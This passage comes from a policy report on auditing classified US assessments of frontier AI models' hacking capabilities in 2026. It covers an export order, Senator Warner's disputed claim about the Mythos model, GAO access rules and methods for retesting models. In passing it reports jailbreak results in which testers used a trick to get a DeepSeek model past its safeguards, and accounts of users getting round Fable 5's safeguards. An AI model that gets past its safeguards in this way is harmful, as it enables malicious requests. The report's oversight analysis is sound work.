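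While it lasted, the order locked Britain's AI Security Institute out of models it was evaluating, which interrupted one of the few independent checks on the US government's judgement. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) reported on 24 June that the order was being challenged in court, but did not name a plaintiff. Anthropic was already suing over the Pentagon's supply-chain decision, and the article may have confused the two cases. Any suit against the order itself would have lost much of its purpose six days later.

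### Senator Warner's claim

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, the day before the order, Senator Mark Warner of the Senate Intelligence Committee said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He cited General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA and of the military's Cyber Command. TechSpot called Warner's claim the most cited explanation for why the government acted so quickly, but no official has publicly said that it was the reason.

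The claim remains unconfirmed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* reports that an unnamed official gave the Associated Press a milder version. The official said that Mythos had identified some weaknesses in highly secure systems within hours during an exercise with US intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

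An attacker who finds a flaw in a system still has to reach it to break in. Warner may have repeated Rudd's words exactly, Rudd may have been summarising loosely, or the anonymous official may have been playing down an embarrassing result. There isn't enough public evidence to decide among these explanations.

The closest thing to a correction came from Shashank Joshi, the journalist who had quoted Warner in *The Economist*. Social media users had turned the quotation into a report that an AI had hacked the NSA. Joshi wrote that it would be a mistake to take the quotation literally, because the result "surely depends" on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and he regretted not adding caveats (Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*). This was his own interpretation, and he did not claim to have seen the test.

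Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of frontier models before release, and a frightening result helped his case. But the exercise did take place, and a senator on the Intelligence Committee is well placed to hear about it. If the NSA wrote down any qualifications to its secret judgement, they may not have reached the public, as happened with Britain's dossier on Iraq.

### Testing a model and estimating a rival

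The NSA could settle much of the argument about Mythos by repeating the exercise, as long as it kept the same version of the model and a record of what the testers did. Nobody could check the estimate of Iraq's drones this way. Even when testers have access to the model, their results are easy to misread because they depend on elicitation (the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do).

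A success proves that the model can do the task under the test's conditions, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of breaking into a certain system on each attempt. Testers who try five times have a 59 percent chance of seeing only failures (0.9⁵), and those who try 30 times still have about a 4 percent chance. Readers can therefore learn little from a classified finding that a model falls below the threshold unless they know how hard the testers tried.

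Estimating a rival's AI capability involves all the difficulties of older intelligence estimates. American testers can download a model that a Chinese company publishes and run the same benchmark on it, and the executive order does not limit the tests to American models. But if a Chinese laboratory keeps its best model secret, analysts have to infer its abilities from spies, intercepted messages, chip purchases and the laboratory's published models. During the freeze on Fable 5, Olivia Shen, a security expert at the University of Sydney, warned that China or others might be developing unreleased models that were just as advanced.

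The main public claims of 2026 mix the two kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Kind of evidence needed | What the public has |
|---|---|---|
| A model passes the cyber threshold | Test | Neither the benchmark nor the threshold |
| Users could get round Fable 5's safeguards | Test | Accounts by Anthropic and outside experts |
| Mythos broke into classified systems | Test | A senator's second-hand account and an unnamed official's milder one |
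| A China-linked group had reached Mythos | Intelligence about a rival | One anonymous source |
| AI will transform hacking within months | Forecast, partly about rivals | A joint statement by five countries |
| AI discoveries threaten encryption | Technical check, and a forecast of who could use them | A statement that does not specify the discoveries |

The forecast about hacking came from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. In late June their agencies warned that frontier models were likely to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. TechSpot quotes them as writing, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The signatories included the NSA's head of cybersecurity and the acting head of CISA.

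The statement was a clear enough warning to companies that had put off fixing old systems, but it is hard to score as a forecast. Like the Rumsfeld Commission's statement about missiles, it includes no probability and no event that would show whether it had come true. A reader who takes "months" to mean less than a year could check it in June 2027, but would first have to decide what counts as a transformation. The agencies may have based the sentence on specific tests or intelligence reports, and a reviewer with access could turn it into a forecast that can be scored.

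The claim about encryption came later, in early December, when the NSA said that discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though a joint statement with other US officials described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Kenneth Dam's committee thought in 1996 that people could debate encryption policy without secret information. That would be harder with this warning, because it depends on discoveries that the officials did not describe. A mathematician who saw them could probably judge how serious they were. Intelligence analysts would have to address the harder question of how soon a hostile government might make the same discoveries.

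The same article cites a *Financial Times* report that security at OpenAI and Anthropic was at or just below level three on a five-level scale, which would leave their models exposed to Chinese and other state-backed hackers. Reuters could not verify this. If it is right, it weakens the distinction between American and rival capabilities, because a government that stole a model would have whatever abilities American testers had found in it. The uncertain part of the estimate would then be whether the theft had happened.

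### The Super Intelligence Force

As of December 2026, there was no public sign that GAO, an inspector general or a congressional committee had reviewed the evidence behind the June order. The administration had started its own, broader study. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and said it would consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and what the federal government should do about them (The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*). If the period began with the announcement, the report is due at the beginning of February 2027.

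The Force's charter covers the risks of AI, how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and how to strengthen its response under existing powers. Officials expect the Force to leave most risk management to industry, and they can extend its work beyond 120 days (Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*). None of the published accounts mentions checking whether earlier classified assessments were sound.

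It would be badly placed to do so. Clayton, a lawyer and former financial regulator who became intelligence director in August, is in charge of the agencies that write the assessments. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, is a member, and his department includes the NSA. The outside participants include Sacks, who had publicly disputed Anthropic's view of the safeguard problem, and Condoleezza Rice, who in 2001 had confirmed the government's protection for open research. Clayton had also told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high," which he considered the main danger.

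A few days before he announced the Force, Trump said that the United States had "a very big lead" in AI. To check that, a reviewer would need good tests of American models, an estimate of the best Chinese ones and someone to compare the two. National Intelligence Estimates traditionally don't make such comparisons. Satellite photographs of launchers could settle the argument over the missile gap, but they can't show what an AI model can do.

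## How an audit of classified AI assessments could work

An auditor checking a classified assessment of an AI model needs the right to see the evidence and the skill to repeat the tests. No single federal body has enough of both. The congressional intelligence committees have the best access but small staffs, and GAO has more people but much weaker access.

### Who may see the evidence

The committees can ask the National Security Agency (NSA) for its classified benchmark and test results, and can issue a subpoena if it refuses. An inspector general can usually read the same files from inside the agency.

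GAO and the intelligence agencies have argued about access for decades. According to McClanahan (2022), in *Testimony Before the House of Representatives Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee*, the Justice Department advised in 1988 that Congress could obtain secret intelligence only through its intelligence committees. When members of Congress tried to confirm GAO's authority in the intelligence authorization act for 2010, the White House threatened a veto. Under the compromise, the director of national intelligence would write the rules for GAO's access.

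The result was Intelligence Community Directive 114, ODNI's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011). It bars agencies from refusing GAO categorically and requires them to justify each refusal in writing. Agencies should generally give cleared auditors any finished intelligence report relevant to a review. But they should generally withhold material from an audit of "core" activities, which include "intelligence analyses and analytical techniques", and they may never hand over information on sources and methods.

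On a plain reading of the directive, GAO's access to the evidence behind the 2026 AI decisions would vary by record.

| Record | GAO's likely access |
|---|---|
| A finished intelligence report on Chinese AI | Generally yes |
| The analysts' drafts and methods behind it | Generally no |
| The NSA's benchmark and test logs | Open to dispute |
| The Commerce Department's own records on its June export order | The directive does not apply, so GAO has its general right to federal records |

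The benchmark is open to dispute because it fits two of the directive's categories. GAO could call it part of administering a government-wide programme, which agencies should generally disclose, while the NSA could call it an analytical technique. Gene Dodaro, then the head of GAO, foresaw this kind of argument in 2011. He welcomed the directive overall but warned that agencies might stretch the word "core", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Are Told to Cooperate with GAO*.

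The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Oversight of Intelligence Community Contractors* (2016) describes a revival of GAO's role after the directive, including work on the agencies' use of contractors. McClanahan, a lawyer who wants Congress to strengthen GAO's powers, therefore goes too far when he says the directive leaves it "basically nothing" to investigate. But he also found a CIA regulation that blocks an obvious way around the problem. If an intelligence committee asks GAO to obtain restricted material, the CIA instead sends it to the committee, whose staff may lack the time or training to analyse it. In 2022, by McClanahan's account, GAO had more employees with the highest clearances than the two committees had staff.

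A request from an intelligence committee is still GAO's best chance of auditing classified AI assessments. In August 2026, the Senate Intelligence Committee told GAO to audit an intelligence unit that helps vet Chinese applicants for student and research visas. The committee could order an audit of AI assessments in the same way and require in its request that GAO's staff see the test logs themselves.

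Britain relies on Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which has nine members from both houses. It can require information from the intelligence agencies, but ministers can withhold sensitive material and the prime minister can remove passages from its reports. The committee sent its report on Russia to the prime minister in October 2019, and the public saw it only in July 2020. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the science ministry, so the committee does not automatically oversee its tests.

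### What the 2027 bills and GAO's plan would add

Both intelligence committees have approved authorization bills for 2027 with long sections on AI. Neither committee's public account of its bill mentions an audit of the classified assessments, although several provisions would make one easier.

According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the Senate version would turn the analytic standards of Directive 203 into law, so a future director could not drop them by rewriting a directive. But the provision covers "all-source" products, which combine several kinds of intelligence. An estimate of China's best model would qualify, but the result of an NSA test on an American model might not. If not, nobody would have to explain the result's uncertainty or state its assumptions.

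Another provision would require an intelligence assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licenses an export of AI technology, including advanced chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The assessment would go to the president and the intelligence committees in unclassified form, with an optional classified annex. This would give auditors a dated judgement written before the decision. The provision would cover only permissions to export, not prohibitions, so it would not have applied to the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

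The Senate bill would also have the NSA's AI Security Center offer outside researchers a test-bed for examining models before release. The committee favours faster clearances or one-time briefings for leading AI researchers, mainly so they can help counter foreign threats. Auditors could use the same researchers and test-bed. Less helpfully, the bill would let the NSA's director evaluate and disseminate intelligence, so the agency that decides which models are dangerous might also write more of the analysis of foreign models.

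The House Intelligence Committee's bill (2026) would write the AI Security Center into law, expand its role, and create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies. It would also give the intelligence community's inspector general law enforcement powers. These powers could help an inspector preserve evidence or pursue someone who had falsified a test log, but they would not help the inspector judge whether the testers had tried hard enough. The bill also contains a warning about record-keeping. The agencies have had to produce audited accounts since 2014, but only one has ever received a clean financial audit, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

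Neither bill had become law by the start of December 2026. Congress passed the previous year's intelligence bill as part of the annual defence act, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The future of the next defence act is uncertain, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties with the White House. Some chairs are also lobbying against a special committee on AI, which would take work away from their own committees.

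GAO's plan for 2027 to 2032, released on 16 October, includes a review of how well federal AI rules work and of the risks from adversaries' use of AI, MeriTalk reported. In May, GAO had already begun a study of how AI changes cyberattacks (GAO's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity*). The plan does not give GAO's auditors any new right to see classified information. GAO also has to compete for specialists while its staff shrinks. Its budget request for 2027 would pay for 3,210 full-time staff, about 10 percent fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024, and FedScoop's *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* describes heavy departures from its IT unit.

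### Research centres as assessors

The government already pays for outside technical expertise through federally funded research and development centres. These are private or university bodies that work for a government sponsor under long-term agreements, with limits on what they may do for anyone else. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of these centres as independent assessors of frontier AI tests. It names centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University.

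The federation objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director both set and apply the threshold. Under the proposal, a centre would check the work and the agencies would keep the final decision. The federation compares this with how the government approves cloud computing services. The centres do not depend on AI companies for money, so they have no financial stake in whether a model is restricted.

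They depend on the Pentagon, though, which includes the NSA. A centre that embarrassed its sponsor might worry about losing its next contract. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the federation has separately proposed a new centre under the Commerce Department that could recruit from the same pool of people as the companies. But the Commerce Department issued the order against Anthropic's models, so it has its own decisions to defend. A centre would be more independent if Congress paid for the audit and received the results directly.

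An extra assessor would also take time and money. The federation considers the cost manageable because the centres it names already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts. Time may be the bigger constraint, since an assessor who needed ten days would use a third of the 30 days the government has with each model.

An assessor who helps make a decision cannot credibly audit it a year later, so the government would need one centre to advise on new models and another to check past decisions. An intelligence committee could order the audit, GAO could design it and choose which models to examine, and the second centre could run the tests.

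### Preserving the decision

The work has to begin on the day officials decide. If auditors ask for the evidence months later, they may get a file that includes things officials learned afterwards, and nobody may remember which version of the model the testers used. Officials should therefore save:

- the judgement in full, with any dissent, probability and confidence level;
- the threshold, and whether officials compared the model with what adversaries could already obtain;
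- a list of the test results and intelligence reports they had;
- the exact version of the model, with its safeguards and settings;
- the log of every test, including the prompts, tools, number of attempts and time spent.

A company may update a model, change its safeguards or retire it within months, so a name is not enough to identify it. The company would have to keep a sealed copy of the weights or deposit one in a secure government facility.

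The NSA could prove to auditors that it had not altered the file since the decision, without having to share the file at the time. On the day of the decision, it could send GAO a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the file and that changes completely if someone edits a single word. The hash would reveal nothing about the contents, but auditors who later received the file could recompute the hash and check whether it matched.

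Saving the threshold is especially important because officials may want to change it. They may find a model useful, or learn that a rival has released a similar one, and decide that the old limit was too low. Those may be good reasons for a new policy, but they do not show that the old test was wrong.

### Repeating the tests

A security-cleared team that had no part in the decision would then test each model twice. First it would repeat the original tests with the original tools, to check whether the agency had measured correctly. Then it would try to get the best performance it could from the model, using any tools that existed at the time of the decision, to check whether the agency had tried hard enough. A model that stays below the threshold in the first round and crosses it in the second was probably more capable than the agency realised.

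A single contrary result is weak evidence when a model is near the threshold. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it completes at least 20 of 40 hacking tasks, and its true success rate is 55 percent. It would complete 22 tasks on average, but by chance it would complete fewer than 20 in about one run in five. The team should therefore repeat close cases several times and report the spread of scores.

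The auditors should retest models that the agency passed as well as those it flagged. Reviewers of older estimates mostly looked at notorious cases. An agency that chose which of its AI decisions to submit would probably leave out the embarrassing ones, while a critic would choose mostly those. GAO could avoid both problems by picking the models at random, using a method it had published in advance.

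Outside evaluations can show the auditors where to look. If Britain's AI Security Institute rated a model's hacking ability much higher than the NSA did, the auditors should compare the testing tools each used before deciding who was right. But outside evaluations are not always independent, because two testers may use the same public benchmark or rely on the same information from the company. They are also scarce, and the Congressional Research Service notes that earlier testing agreements between the Commerce Department's standards institute and Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency.

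Finally, the auditors would publish a summary with a grade for each kind of judgement, such as "supported", "supported with less confidence" or "not supported". They would say how many models they retested and how many results changed, and print the agency's reply. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that the government has long published technical limits in export rules, such as key lengths for encryption, while keeping its methods of assessment secret. If officials published a similar limit for AI, readers could also judge whether the limit was sensible, whereas an audit against a secret limit can show only that the agency applied it consistently.

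Estimates of a rival's unreleased models need a different check. Auditors can examine whether the evidence supported the estimate, as past reviewers did. They can also wait and test the rival's new models as they are released. If analysts had judged in June that no Chinese company was likely to match a certain American model within a year, a match in that time would count against the forecast. The lack of a match would be weaker evidence for it, since a company might be hiding its best work. With enough forecasts that included probabilities, auditors could measure their accuracy with a Brier score.

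### An invented audit of 40 models

Suppose the NSA has tested 40 models, flagged 10 as above the threshold, and passed the other 30. The auditors retest all 10 flagged models and confirm 7. They also retest 15 of the 30 passed models, chosen at random, and find 2 above the threshold.

The auditors sampled half of the passed models and found 2 above the threshold, which implies about 4 in the whole group. Adding the 7 confirmed models gives about 11 above the threshold, of which the agency missed about 4, or 36 percent. The agency also wrongly flagged 3 models. An audit of only the flagged models would have found those 3 false alarms but none of the missed models.

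The estimate of 4 is very uncertain. There must be at least 2 missed models, because the auditors found them. If there were 8, a random sample of 15 would still contain 2 or fewer of them about 11 percent of the time. A standard calculation gives a 95 percent range of 2 to 10 missed models. The agency may therefore have missed anything from 2 of 9 dangerous models (22 percent) to 10 of 17 (59 percent). The audit would not support a newspaper report that "the NSA misses a third of dangerous models."

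That range assumes that the retests are always right. If they wrongly put 5 percent of harmless models above the threshold, a sample of this size would produce almost one false discovery on average. One of the 2 missed models might then be the auditors' mistake, so the auditors should test both again before publishing anything.

Auditors could learn more from the same 15 retests by concentrating on close calls. Suppose 10 of the 30 passed models had scored just below the threshold and the other 20 far below it. The auditors could retest all 10 close calls and a random 5 of the rest. If they found 2 models above the threshold among the close calls and none among the others, their best estimate would be 2 missed models. Scaling up 2 in 15 to all 30 models would give 4, but this would be wrong because close calls are overrepresented in the retests. The auditors would also have to state that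 five retests are weak evidence about the 20 low scorers.

When only 30 models have passed, the simplest remedy is to retest them all, if the budget allows. This would remove the uncertainty from sampling but not the errors in the tests themselves. Sampling is more useful once the agency has judged hundreds of models, or if each retest takes a skilled team several weeks.

### A trial with public evidence

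Researchers could practise much of this now on Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published evaluations of some of them. In September 2025 it compared three models from China's DeepSeek with four American ones. It reported that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

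Later independent evidence supports the general direction of the first finding. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. But an average lag in months across many kinds of task can't confirm a 20 percent gap on two of them. To check the centre's figure, researchers would have to run the same versions of the models on the same tasks and see how much the gap changed with better tools.

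The finding about safeguards needs a different retest because it depends on which trick the testers used. Researchers should try several, including some that work best on American models. A large gap would be strong evidence of how the models behave in general if it persisted across these tricks, but weak evidence if it depended on a single one.

Independent checks are especially useful here because the centre belongs to a department that promotes American technology, and its findings suited that department. Such a trial would also show how often two competent teams disagree about the same model when neither has anything to hide. Auditors need to know this before they treat a disagreement with the NSA as a fault.

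Outsiders may have limited material to practise on. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate", but for censorship and Communist Party talking points rather than hacking. Hickok cites a reported request that the centre stop publishing its assessments. If the centre complied, outsiders would be left with older models to practise on.

### Protecting the tests and the models

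An audit would show secret test questions to more people, making a leak more likely. Auditors can reduce the risk by working inside the agency's secure rooms and by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. New questions would also improve the test by helping to detect whether a model was trained on the old ones, which is likely if it solves 80 percent of the old questions but only 50 percent of the new ones.

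If the published summary named the models that had passed, readers could also use those models' scores on public hacking tests to estimate the secret threshold. The auditors could publish totals without names, or delay the names until the agency had replaced the benchmark.

An audit would also have to protect companies' secrets. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the framework must include protections for intellectual property and confidentiality, and against insider theft. A sealed archive of the best American models would be a very attractive target for foreign spies. The alternative is to leave each model on its developer's computers, but then the developer might see the government's questions. A research centre could hold both the model and the questions offline during a retest, then delete its copy of the weights.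 Since companies take part voluntarily, some might still refuse, and the auditors should report how many did.

### Results that change after the decision

People keep finding better ways to use an AI model after its release. A team that retests a model a year later may get far more out of it than the original testers could have, and may blame them unfairly. This is why the second run should use only tools that existed at the time of the original test. The auditors could add a third run with current tools and report it separately. If old models regularly do much better in the third run, the agency should lower its threshold to leave a margin, even if its testers did nothing wrong.

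A decision can also prevent the harm that would have shown it to be right. This problem arises when officials act on forecasts, but it affects tests of AI models less because auditors can still run a restricted model in a laboratory. They can check whether it could do what officials feared, but not whether criminals would have used it. Models of similar ability that remained available might provide some evidence on that.

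### Politics and speed

The executive order gives officials a say in which outside companies get early access to a powerful model. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An audit might expose such favouritism, for instance by finding that models from disfavoured companies were flagged on weaker evidence than other companies' models.

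Politicians could misuse an audit just as easily. The incoming Democratic chairmen have an interest in a finding that the Trump administration invented a danger, and the administration has an interest in being cleared. Selecting assessments at random makes it harder for either side to choose cases that suit it. It would also help if the leaders of both parties on a committee agreed on the questions before anyone saw a result, and if the auditors had to publish their findings even when they disappointed whoever had asked for them. An agency head could still withhold the logs, so the summary should list every refusal.

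Speed is harder to deal with. In 2026, Epoch AI found that models stayed at the top of its AI capabilities index for a median of about seven weeks. The typical delay in the reviews of older estimates was 21 months, long enough at that pace for about a dozen models to take the lead. An audit that slow would come too late to help decide whether to restrict a particular model.

Within two weeks of a decision, an inspector general could check, without running new tests, whether the file was complete and the test results supported the stated judgement. Such a check might have revealed in June whether the Commerce Department had more than verbal evidence against Fable 5. The retests could follow once a year on a sample of all decisions.

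By then most of the models in the sample would be obsolete, but the error rate might still apply. If the same office was still using the same benchmark and the same amount of effort, a tendency to miss a third of dangerous models would probably affect new models too. If the agency had since rewritten the benchmark, the auditors could run the new version on the archived models to see whether it caught the ones the old version had missed.
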